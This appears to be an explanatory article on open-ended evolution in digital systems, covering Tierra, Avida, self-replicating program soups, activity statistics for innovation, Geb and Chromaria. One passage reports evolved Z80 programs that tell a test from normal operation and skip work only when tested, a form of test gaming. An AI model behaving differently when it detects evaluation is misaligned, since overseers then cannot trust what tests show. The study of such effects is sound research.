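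Parasites also helped preserve diversity. Ray switched mutation off and put hosts of 20 different lengths together. After 30 million steps, only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the trial with one kind of parasite added, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million steps. Parasites die out where hosts become rare, because they can no longer find a copying routine within range, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

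Programs also became much better at copying themselves. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Nobody scored programs on length, but Ray had chosen to give them equal time slices in some runs, which favoured short ones.

Ray also ran programs for up to 2.86 billion steps without giving size any direct advantage. In the longest of these runs, most programs stayed between 80 and 89 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million steps. After that, periods of stability alternated with periods of rapid change, but Ray saw no lasting move to much larger or smaller sizes. When he favoured large programs, their length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, although one run produced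 genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

Ray considered this open-ended evolution. One run of 2.56 billion steps had produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, but that number doesn't show how many were useful innovations, which later activity statistics tried to measure. The parasites and the defences against them are better evidence of adaptive novelty because each changed how a program reproduced, though all of them were ways of getting copied. Tierra did not reward particular tasks, and its programs gained no ability that a person would have asked for. Ray quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which develop their own criteria of success may not be useful for human purposes.

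### How copying errors limit length

Two of Ray's communities died after their genomes had grown long, probably because the programs could no longer copy themselves accurately. A simple calculation shows why length causes this problem. Suppose that one type of program copies itself s times as fast as its competitors, and that each instruction has a probability u of changing during copying. The chance that a copy of length L contains no errors is:

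(1 − u)ᴸ ≈ e^(−uL)

In the time a competitor makes one copy, the faster program makes s copies, of which s × e^(−uL) are perfect on average. If this number is below 1, the faster type loses ground even though it is the fittest, because errors destroy it more quickly than selection can spread it. It can persist only if:

L < ln(s)/u

Biologists call this limit the error threshold. For a program of 80 instructions with a twofold advantage, u must be below 0.693/80, or about 0.0087. The formula assumes that any error removes the advantage, but some errors are harmless, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

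Tierra's copying error rate was between 0.0004 and 0.001 per instruction. Assuming a twofold advantage for illustration, the limit is between about 690 and 1,730 instructions, not counting random bit flips elsewhere in memory. Both communities died shortly after their dominant genome length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Their genomes had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. In one community, the last few programs that could still reproduce had sterile offspring. Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted", and the estimated limit fits his explanation.

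The limit on program length matters for capability because harder tasks generally need longer programs. Halving the error rate doubles the maximum length. Raising the advantage is much less effective, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the advantage. Increasing the advantage from 2 to 32 makes the maximum length only five times greater.

### Avida: logic functions that earn processor time

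Avida kept Tierra's self-copying programs but added tasks. Its programs receive 32-bit strings as input. If a program outputs the correct result of a logic function on the researchers' list, the system speeds up that program's processor, so it copies itself sooner. By default, programs cannot run each other's code, which rules out Tierra's kind of parasite.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test Darwin's idea that complex organs evolve through useful intermediate stages. The experiment rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest, such as NOT, which turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, doubled a program's speed. Harder functions multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 at every position where they match. A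 program could earn each reward only once in its lifetime, and the rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed both NOT and EQU ran 64 times as fast as one of the same length that performed neither.

The only logic instruction in Avida's language is nand, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus other instructions that move the inputs and results to the right places. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself.

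Every population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but couldn't perform any of the nine functions. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The error rate was 0.0025 per instruction copied, and each copy also had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. A run lasted almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

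With all nine functions rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, testing all 36 possible choices with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once for every choice, so it did not depend on any particular simpler function or pair of them. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tested more distinct genomes on average than the fully rewarded populations did (about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million).

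In one population that evolved EQU, the first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 also contributed to simpler functions, so earlier rewards for those functions had already preserved much of the code that EQU needed.

The mutation just before EQU appeared removed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this damaged genome. One of their descendants acquired EQU with its next mutation, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that descendant, it could no longer perform EQU. A rule that immediately removed every inferior program would have eliminated this lineage.

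Avida's programs therefore gained abilities that a person can test from outside. The researchers did not specify how to perform the functions, and the populations evolved EQU by very different routes, with between 51 and 721 generations in which the genome changed. But the researchers chose the functions, ranked them by difficulty and rewarded each one. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it would have lowered fitness if EQU had earned no reward. In the population studied closely, the winning lineage eventually performed all nine functions. No further functions were rewarded, so a program could then increase its fitness only by copying itself more efficiently.

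### Replicators without a designed ancestor

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written replicator. *Computational Life* describes experiments that start without one, although they weren't the first to do so. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-replicating programs in Lisp by random search.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues mostly used BFF, a modified version of the deliberately minimal language Brainfuck. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. The other values do nothing, except zero, which loops use as a signal to stop.

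In each round, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a string of 128 bytes and runs it. It then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. Nothing scores the programs, and their number never changes. But a program can rewrite itself or its partner while it runs. If the first half happens to contain a loop that copies the whole half over the second, two copies return to the soup. Each can then overwrite another program.

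The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, because a soup full of copies takes up much less space than a random one. Replicators took over in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Three further experiments, each with 1,000 runs, tested possible explanations:

- In runs of only 128 rounds, takeovers happened 3 times in 1,000. Replicators present at the start therefore could not explain most of the takeovers.
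- When the researchers added one hand-written replicator and ran the soup for 128 rounds, it took over in 22 per cent of runs. A working replicator often disappears, since another program can overwrite it before it spreads.
- With no random mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the longer runs had a takeover.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), weakens that conclusion. They pointed out that the original method detected when replicators took over, not when the first one appeared. They built a detector that runs a program repeatedly beside random partners and checks how much of it survives in the copies. On average, they had to test about 5 million programs to find the first replicator in a BFF soup,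 compared with 29 million when they drew programs completely at random. When they drew the bytes so that about half were instructions, it took only 450,000.

Interaction finds replicators in BFF faster than uniform random sampling does, but more slowly than a method that needed a person to choose how often instructions should appear. Interaction also lets a replicator spread, because programs can overwrite each other only when they interact.

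Whether replicators arise also depends on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. They also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, and a variant of it. Hand-written replicators spread well in both, but no replicator arose from random bytes, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicators the researchers could write were 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in the variant, much longer than the first ones to arise in the other languages.

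These soups had no designed ancestor and no reward for useful work. Replicators emerged in them, and different replicators then competed. In a Forth soup on a grid, several versions of the replicator still coexisted after 20,000 rounds. Nothing in these experiments favoured programs that could do more than copy themselves, so a replicator that fills a soup of 131,072 programs may still be unable to add two numbers.

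### Replication and arithmetic in the same program

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a reward for arithmetic to a soup of this kind. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplication, so a program that squares a number has to add repeatedly.

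The researchers divided the programs among 32 separate grids, called niches, and gave each niche its own polynomial, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. There were 18 linear, 10 quadratic and 4 cubic tasks. In each round the system tests a program on three different inputs between 0 and 15. A program that fails any of them has a 0.3 chance of interacting with another program. One that passes has a chance of:

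1 − 0.3 × k/512

Here k is the average number of steps the program used in the test, up to a maximum of 512. One evolved program for 2n used 55 steps, giving it a chance of about 0.97. When two programs interact, the system joins them, runs the result and splits it again, as in BFF. The partner comes from a neighbouring cell 95 per cent of the time and otherwise from anywhere in the population. Each program also has a 1 in 64 chance per round of having one of its bytes replaced at random.

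Passing the test gives a program more chances to reproduce, but the program must still copy itself. A program that calculates perfectly but cannot replicate will eventually disappear. Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could do both.

The first successful replicators alternated between instructions that load two bytes and instructions that write them to the other program. This method takes up all 32 bytes and leaves no room for arithmetic. As these replicators spread, the number of solved tasks fell. The number rose again when they were replaced by replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which need as few as four bytes.

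To find out whether the tasks caused this change, Cicala and colleagues ran 100 soups with the tasks and 100 without them. The compact replicators took over in both cases, because random changes are less likely to break them. They took over faster with the tasks, even though every selected pair interacted in the runs without tasks, which should have given replicators more opportunities to spread. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a longer copying loop built from a different instruction. This loop reliably replaced the early replicators in runs with tasks, but the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds in runs without them.

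Some programs behaved differently during the test. The Z80 has a storage location called register D, which held the input during a test but was always zero during an interaction. A minority of programs evolved to check this value and stop early in the test. Others skipped their copying routine in the test, which saved 32 to 46 steps. Using more steps lowered a program's chance of interacting, so these shortcuts were worthwhile, although nobody had set out to evolve programs that could tell a test from an interaction.

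The harder tasks also depended on contact between niches. Isolated niches solved only linear polynomials. When 5 per cent of pairings were drawn from the whole population, code from solved niches could spread to harder ones, but at 50 per cent, populations solved fewer tasks. When the researchers devoted the entire population to one task at a time, it solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. The researchers supplied all 32 polynomials but didn't specify which solution should lead to which. They later traced a common path between solved niches and used it as a training sequence, which worked better on the quadratic and cubic tasks than a simple sequence from easy to hard.

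In a control experiment of 2,000 runs, the system copied one program over the other whenever two interacted, so programs did not have to copy themselves and could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. The researchers counted a task as solved when at least a tenth of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 possible inputs. With built-in copying, programs solved quadratic tasks in more than 96 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 50 to 60 per cent when they had to copy themselves. They solved cubic tasks in 21.0 to 30.8 per cent of runs with built-in copying and 3.8 to 7.0 per cent without it.

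Self-replication led populations to solutions by a wider variety of routes, but it made them worse at the tasks. For example, of two programs that evolved to compute n + 1, the one that had to copy itself used nine bytes, while the one that the system copied used three. The compact copying routines would have evolved without any tasks, but the arithmetic depended on the researchers' list of polynomials and had to fit in the same 32 bytes as the copying code.

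## How open-endedness is measured, and which systems pass

Counting different forms, as Ray did with program lengths in Tierra, doesn't show which were useful. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard began working on statistics that separate the innovations a population keeps from those it drops. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard turned these statistics into a test of whether a system's evolution is open-ended.

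### Counting how long innovations last

The researcher first decides what counts as a component. It can be a gene, a whole genome or a biological family, as long as it can appear in the population, pass to later generations and disappear. Each component then gets a counter, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The count is the component's activity:

aᵢ(t) = number of time steps up to t in which component i has existed

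If the component is absent at time t, its activity is zero. The counter is based on the assumption that useful innovations tend to persist and useless ones to vanish.

Three numbers describe the whole population. Diversity, D, is the number of components present. Total activity is the sum of their counters, and mean activity is that sum divided by D. A fourth number, new activity, measures whether useful innovations are still arriving. In its original version, the researcher picks a narrow band of activity around the level that luck alone could explain, adds up the activity of the components inside it, and divides by D.

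Finding that level requires a comparison, because a useless gene can also last a long time by chance. Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside the real population. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen parent reproduces in the shadow, with the same mutation rate. Whenever an organism dies in the real run, a random member of the shadow dies too. Because these choices are random, no component in the shadow can survive because it is useful, so any activity in the real run beyond the shadow's is evidence of adaptation.

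Channon pointed out a flaw in this shadow in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). After a few million steps of random selection, the shadow contains organisms quite unlike the real ones, so it no longer shows how chance alone would change the real population. Channon therefore records both populations at regular intervals and resets the shadow to an exact copy of the real run after each record. He also subtracts the shadow's activity component by component, instead of comparing totals at the end.

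Suppose a population has three components after 100 such records. Component A has been there throughout, B has come and gone, and C appeared ten records ago:

| Component | Records present in real run | Records present in shadow | Normalised activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 |

B survived no better than it would have under random selection, although it looks fairly successful on the raw count. The total normalised activity is 64, the mean is about 21 and the median is 6.

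Channon uses the most negative value in the run to estimate how far chance can move a counter in either direction. If −2 is the lowest value here, any component above 2 counts as adaptive. C was new at the record when its activity first reached 3, and new activity at that record was 3/3, or 1. A component can be new only once, so new activity then returns to zero until another component crosses the threshold.

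The example also shows why Channon prefers the median to the mean. If A kept gaining forever while B and C stayed the same, that one old gene would make the mean rise without limit, but the median would stay at 6.

### Bounded and unbounded activity

Bedau and colleagues sorted systems into three classes, and Channon spelled out the variants of the third:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
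|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3a: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 3b: unbounded activity | bounded | positive | unbounded |
| 3c: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

A class 2 system keeps producing useful innovations but loses old ones about as fast. Only class 3 counts as open-ended. A statistic is "unbounded" only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as time goes to infinity. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, because a statistic that grows with the square root of time has no ceiling but still counts as bounded, since √t/t approaches zero.

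The first systems tested this way were Echo and the fossil record. In Echo, John Holland's simulated ecosystem, agents carry strings of letters that determine whom they fight, trade with and mate with. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the chance of interaction and a tax on the agents' resources. With mutation near zero or near its maximum, Echo did no better than its shadow and fell into class 1. With moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a fairly high tax, it reached class 2. It never reached class 3 because its diversity always levelled off.

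The fossil record passed the test. In two data sets, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, the number of families rose over roughly the past half-billion years. The comparison with Echo somewhat favors the fossils, though. Nobody can run a shadow model of the Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that a family must be well adapted to leave fossils. They also acknowledged that recent rocks yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the rise.

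### Kinds of open-endedness

Activity statistics can detect only changes in the components that the researcher chose beforehand. If single cells evolved into animals, a count of genes might show a burst of activity, but it wouldn't show that a new kind of organism had appeared. Partly for this reason, researchers now distinguish several kinds of open-ended evolution. Packard and colleagues set out four, called the Tokyo categories after a 2018 workshop. Each requires a system to go on generating something:

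1. Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions.
2. Evolution of evolvability, meaning changes in how readily a lineage can adapt.
3. Major transitions, in which organisms that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger one that reproduces as a whole.
4. Semantic evolution, in which meanings change, as when users of a web service combine its tags in new ways.

One system can show several of these at once. The list's weak point is the word "interesting", which Packard and colleagues admit is vague and subjective. They offered the categories as provisional and did not agree on the best scheme.

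Emily Dolson and colleagues published the MODES toolbox in 2019. As Soros and colleagues recount, Dolson's group had earlier listed signs that evolution is not open-ended, such as a population that stops changing or stops growing more complex. MODES turns four of those signs into measurements. Change counts components that have entered the population since the last check, and novelty counts only those that have never been there before. A system that cycles among the same ten genomes would therefore score on change but not on novelty. Complexity measures how much of a genome matters to the organism's fitness, and ecology measures how varied the population is.

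MODES replaces the shadow with a filter that ignores components whose descendants die out quickly. This makes MODES easier to apply to different systems. Channon objects in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) that the filter removes only components that fail to persist, whereas a shadow is meant to remove those that persist by luck.

*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) shows why it helps to measure novelty, complexity and adaptation separately. The study used simulated cells that can stay together after dividing and form multicellular groups. To measure complexity much as MODES does, the researchers disabled one instruction of a genome at a time, competed the altered strain against the original, and counted the instructions whose loss reduced fitness. They measured adaptation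 by competing each stage's most common genome against the population from the stage before. Over about 20,000 cell generations, one lineage produced ten distinct body forms. Novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes moved in different directions, so a new form need not be fitter or more complex. The researchers chose this population from 40 for its unusual shape, so it can't show how common such histories are.

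### Novel but learnable

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition that doesn't mention evolution. A system produces a series of artefacts, which might be organisms, theories or game strategies. An observer watches and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error about the artefact at time T, after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

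- Novelty: if the observer stops learning at t, then for any later artefact there is a still later one that it predicts even worse.
- Learnability: the more of the series the observer has seen before T, the smaller its error about the artefact at T.

A series of mathematics textbooks, each building on the last, meets both conditions. A student who stops after the third will find the ninth harder to predict than the fifth, and reading the books in between makes the ninth easier to predict. The screen of random pictures that traps a curious robot fails both conditions once the observer knows how likely each picture is, because the hundredth picture is no harder to predict than the tenth and watching more pictures doesn't help.

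Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the choice of error measure. A series of proofs might be learnable for a mathematician but look like noise to everyone else. The definition also applies to systems without genomes or populations, for which activity statistics would be hard to define. However, it doesn't require that what the observer learns from the artefacts be useful.

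### Geb, the system that passed

The strongest claim that an artificial system has passed the activity test rests on 2006 results from Geb, Channon's own simulation. Its agents live on a 20-by-20 grid, with at most one agent per square. Each agent has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genome and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can mate with the agent in front, kill it, turn left, turn right or move forward. There is no food or score. Whether an agent leaves offspring depends only on what it and the other agents do, so Geb is an example of implicit selection.

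In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. Its members kept one another moving by using their neighbours' signals as inputs. The offspring usually landed on the far side of the victim, out of the parent's way. Then came "rebels" that could turn to face these agents and hold their direction while attacking. After that, Channon could see that the population was still changing but could no longer work out what most agents were doing.

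For the test, he treated parts of the growth rules as components and counted only rules that an agent's development used. He ran the original test 20 times. The typical run he reported lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Total and mean activity kept rising, diversity levelled off and new activity stayed positive, which put Geb in class 3b.

Channon himself then challenged the result, because his doubts about the drifting shadow and the use of the mean both applied to it. The median also rose in both the shadow and the real run. He then did another 20 runs with a shadow that he reset every thousand steps. In a typical run of about eight million steps, median activity rose even after he subtracted the effect of luck, and Geb passed again. Three of these 20 populations effectively died out, and two stagnated when their only species stopped reproducing.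 Channon attributes these failures to the small world, which holds at most 400 agents.

Channon reports an outside check in 2005 that concerned the test more than Geb. Stout and Spector tried to get a false pass from systems that nobody would call lifelike, including populations under pure genetic drift and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals, but none passed. Stout and Spector concluded that steady innovation and lasting success are hard to combine, because the demands on organisms must keep changing while old adaptations stay useful. Their result makes a false pass less likely, but the person who built Geb also revised the test and ran it.

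Channon has also disputed the rival claims of Carlo Maley, who reported unbounded evolution in two models, Urmodel 3 and Urmodel 4. Channon answered that Urmodel 3 produced less new activity than its shadow, that Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow, and that Maley had examined both only during their initial growth.

### A five-step procedure

Channon's 2024 procedure arranges these ideas so that most systems drop out early, before the researcher has done much work:

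1. Compute total activity without a shadow. If it levels off, stop.
2. Add a shadow that resets after every record, and compute normalised activity.
3. Check that new activity stays positive while total and median activity keep growing.
4. Enlarge the world and see whether the greatest complexity of an individual rises each time.
5. Work out how fast complexity rises with the size of the world.

Step 4 is necessary because a computer's finite memory prevents diversity from growing forever. A researcher can instead show that each limit rises when the computer gets bigger, a property that David Ackley calls indefinite scalability. According to Channon, the only artificial systems without human input that had passed step 1 were Pichler's computational ecosystem and Geb, and only Geb had passed step 3. Geb was also the only one that anyone had taken through step 4.

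Geb did much less well on step 5. Complexity here means the number of active "genes" that help build an agent's network. Channon found that it grows only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. According to his fitted formula, each doubling of the world's width and of the maximum number of neurons adds fewer than two genes. The formula gives about 16 genes for the largest runs, and about 53 for a world a million times wider, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Geb's evolution may well be unbounded in Channon's sense, but on this evidence no practical amount of computing would lead it to anything complicated.

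### Other candidates

De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents roam a 50-by-50 grid, eat one another and inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the kinds of prey they can detect. In 20 runs of two million simulation steps each, raw total activity seemed unbounded in eight runs and bounded in four, and was unclear in the other eight. None passed step 3. New activity was mostly zero, and the normalised totals fell below zero.

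The gap between the two results shows how much of a system's apparent success can disappear when it is compared with a shadow. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that the system might still pass if they tracked individuals or species. They defined a component as a single trait value, such as a speed of 3, so a new combination of familiar traits didn't count as new. They also judged the curves by eye, so another observer might classify the unclear runs differently.

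Genelife, by Packard and McCaskill, adds genomes to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Each live cell carries a genome that determines the rule it follows, so the rules can evolve. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report that new activity stayed positive in several versions. This is a weaker result than Geb's, because class 2 systems also have positive new activity. The editors say Genelife has potential for further work and do not claim that it passed the whole test.

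In the same issue, Stepney and Hickinbotham studied Stringmol, a system of self-copying strings in which hosts and parasites evolve against each other. They began with a general activity measure, then had to invent new measures for particular innovations. They argue that any open-ended system will require this. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites their work for the conclusion that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure fixed in advance.

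### A trained model as the judge

A large model trained on human pictures or text might detect kinds of novelty that nobody has defined in advance. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues tried this in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) using CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They used these lists to compare each new frame of a simulation with the earlier frame it most resembled. A simulation scored well if its new frames kept differing from all the earlier ones. The method let them search all 262,144 rules in a family of grid worlds that includes the Game of Life.

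Scoring frames with CLIP saves a person from watching hundreds of thousands of simulations, but it tests much less than the statistics used on Geb. A score from a limited number of frames doesn't measure what happens in the long run. The method also has no shadow run for comparison, and it doesn't require anything in the pictures to reproduce, inherit anything or be useful to an organism. Because CLIP is fixed, it can also miss differences it didn't learn to represent in training.

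### Bacteria in a constant flask

The best biological benchmark is an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask with the same small supply of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the sugar runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). The researchers freeze samples so they can thaw an ancestor and have it compete with its descendants.

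Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves for fitness over 50,000 generations:

w = 1 + at/(t + b)  and  w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is time in generations, and each curve has its own constants a and b. The first curve flattens out at 1 + a. The second, a power law, slows down but has no upper limit. If a were 0.1, every doubling of 1 + bt would raise fitness by about 7 per cent. The power law fitted the data better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later data well, while the other curve predicted values that were too low.

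So fitness can keep rising for a very long time even when the environment never changes. Most of this improvement is in growing on the same glucose in the same flask. Packard and colleagues describe how biologists distinguish performance innovations, which make an organism more efficient at its present way of life, from niche innovations, which open up a new one. One of the twelve populations did produce a niche innovation. After about 31,000 generations, it evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start but that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

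One such event in twelve populations over tens of thousands of generations is a low rate of innovation. Bedau and colleagues guessed that bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady supply of nutrients, would show class 2 dynamics because space and time limit them. The fitness curve would count as bounded under their definition, since a power law with an exponent below 1 grows more slowly than time.

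### The limits of a pass

No finite run can prove that a trend is unbounded, because activity that rises for eight million steps may level off at the nine-millionth. Stopping too early can also make evolution look finished, as it would have during Tierra's long stable periods, which ended in sudden change. Channon accepts this limit and recommends that researchers state how far they have followed a trend, in generations and world size, instead of claiming that it never ends.

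The other weakness of activity statistics is that they rise with anything that helps a component persist, and longer runs would not fix this. A gene for a slightly better way to kill a neighbour counts the same as a gene for solving equations. Geb's agents passed with five possible actions and behaviour that their designer could not interpret, and the test did not require them to perform any task outside their grid.

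## Why digital evolution stops producing novelty

Most simulated evolution soon settles into a nearly stable state and then produces nothing qualitatively new, as Taylor observed in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015). These systems have variation, inheritance and selection, so Lewontin's three conditions are not enough for open-ended evolution. Researchers have blamed missing ingredients, too few possible forms, dynamics that are too predictable, and runs that are too small or too short.

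### What a typical system lacks

Taylor proposed five requirements for open-ended evolution and considers them necessary and together sufficient. He uses "drive" to mean a pressure on the whole population to keep changing, rather than an agent's internal drive, such as hunger.

| Requirement | Where typical systems fall short |
|---|---|
| Individuals robust enough to reproduce | Von Neumann's self-copying patterns cannot repair themselves, and a neighbour can easily disrupt them |
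| A medium that allows practically unlimited kinds of individual and interaction | Much work lets organisms evolve new ways to process information, but not new senses or new ways to act |
| Parents that can produce more complex offspring | Tierra's programs can, but the simulated processor that interprets them cannot evolve |
| Mutations that lead from one viable form to others | Populations get stuck where every small change is harmful |
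| A continuing drive for evolution | Many systems lack the ecological interactions through which organisms keep changing the conditions for one another |

Tierra and Avida stop programs from overwriting each other. Taylor thinks this protection was critical to keeping evolution going for so long. But it also isolates the programs, which weakens the drive.

The lack of a continuing drive fits the results from Avida well. Avida rewarded nine logic functions, and once a lineage performed all of them, nothing the other programs did made another function advantageous.

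Taylor's claim that the five requirements are sufficient is less informative than it looks, because describing a medium with unlimited forms, viable paths between them and constant pressure to move along those paths already comes close to describing open-ended evolution. Taylor also argued from existing systems and didn't test the requirements separately.

In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), Taylor distinguished three kinds of novelty. In a world of simulated animals, a limb of a new length would be exploratory, because the description of the world already covers it. Legs would be expansive if the animals had only slithered before. Flight would be transformational, because describing it would require a new concept. He concluded that the conditions biologists usually discuss explain only exploratory novelty. The other two kinds depend on what organisms are made of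 and on the laws of their world, so animals in a world without air would not evolve flight even if competition increased.

### Removing a condition in Chromaria

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed a shorter list and built a world to test it. They hypothesised that open-ended evolution needs four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
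2. New individuals create new ways to meet that criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
3. Individuals decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals limits their size or complexity.

Soros and Stanley left fitness off the list because ranking individuals can eliminate one that looks poor now but would have led to something new.

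Their world, Chromaria, contains coloured creatures controlled by evolved neural networks. Each creature starts at the centre, moves around and gets one attempt to plant itself. It succeeds only if its mix of colours roughly matches the mix it senses where it stops. The program sorts pixels into eight colours and compares each colour's proportion in the creature and in the patch. The differences must add up to less than 1. A creature that is half black and half red would fail on a completely black patch, where the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It would pass on a patch that is 60 per cent black and 40 per cent red, where the total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

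Every creature that plants itself eventually reproduces, and its body stays in the world permanently. At first, the only workable places to plant are at the coloured border. Later creatures can plant on the bodies of earlier ones, so a creature with new colours can give others new places to plant.

To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley prevented creatures from sensing each other. They ran five normal and five restricted populations in each of two worlds, with 50,000 reproductions per run. They then measured how widely the creatures' paths varied:

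| World's border | Creatures cannot sense each other | Normal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue | 379.8 | 1,272.9 |
| Magenta and blue | 625.3 | 1,579.4 |

Every normal population spread into new colours and places but no restricted population did, so interaction made a large difference in Chromaria. This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the restriction removes every planting site that earlier creatures could have provided. The variation in paths also doesn't show whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end of a run. In the magenta world, the normal runs all tended towards a similar ring of mostly black creatures.

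The first condition is also a matter of degree. Soros, Cheney and Stanley found in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016) that too strict a criterion makes a population converge. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) describes further experiments on the hypothesised conditions, also in Chromaria. To show that a condition is necessary in general, researchers would have to remove it in quite different worlds and see evolution stall each time.

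### Combining individuals to get more possibilities

A system with a finite number of possible forms must eventually run out of new ones. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) adds fission, fusion and cooperation to the usual Darwinian conditions. *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (Sayama, 2018) gives a mathematical reason why combining individuals could help.

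Suppose a world has ten types of element, and selection can act on groups as well as on single elements. The order within a group doesn't matter and types can repeat, as in a water molecule with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen. The number of possible groups of k members drawn from n types is:

(n + k − 1)! / (k! × (n − 1)!)

For ten types this gives:

| Members in the group | Possible groups |
|---|---|
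| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 220 |
| 5 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 92,378 |

Even ten types of element can form infinitely many groups if the groups can have any finite size. Sayama calls this jump from finite to infinite a cardinality leap, after the mathematical term for the size of a set. He describes a second leap, from a countable infinity to an uncountable one, but that would require groups with infinitely many members, which no computer could hold.

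Selection among groups requires a rule that can score a group of any size. Sayama used a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. His model, Hash Chemistry, starts with ten particles in a square. Each particle has one of 1,000 types and moves at random. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random group of particles that are close together.
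2. It applies the hash function to the list of their types and scales the result to a score f between 0 and 1.
3. It deletes the group with probability 1 − f. With probability f, reduced where particles are crowded, it adds a copy of the whole group.
4. It gives each particle a 1 per cent chance of changing to a random type.

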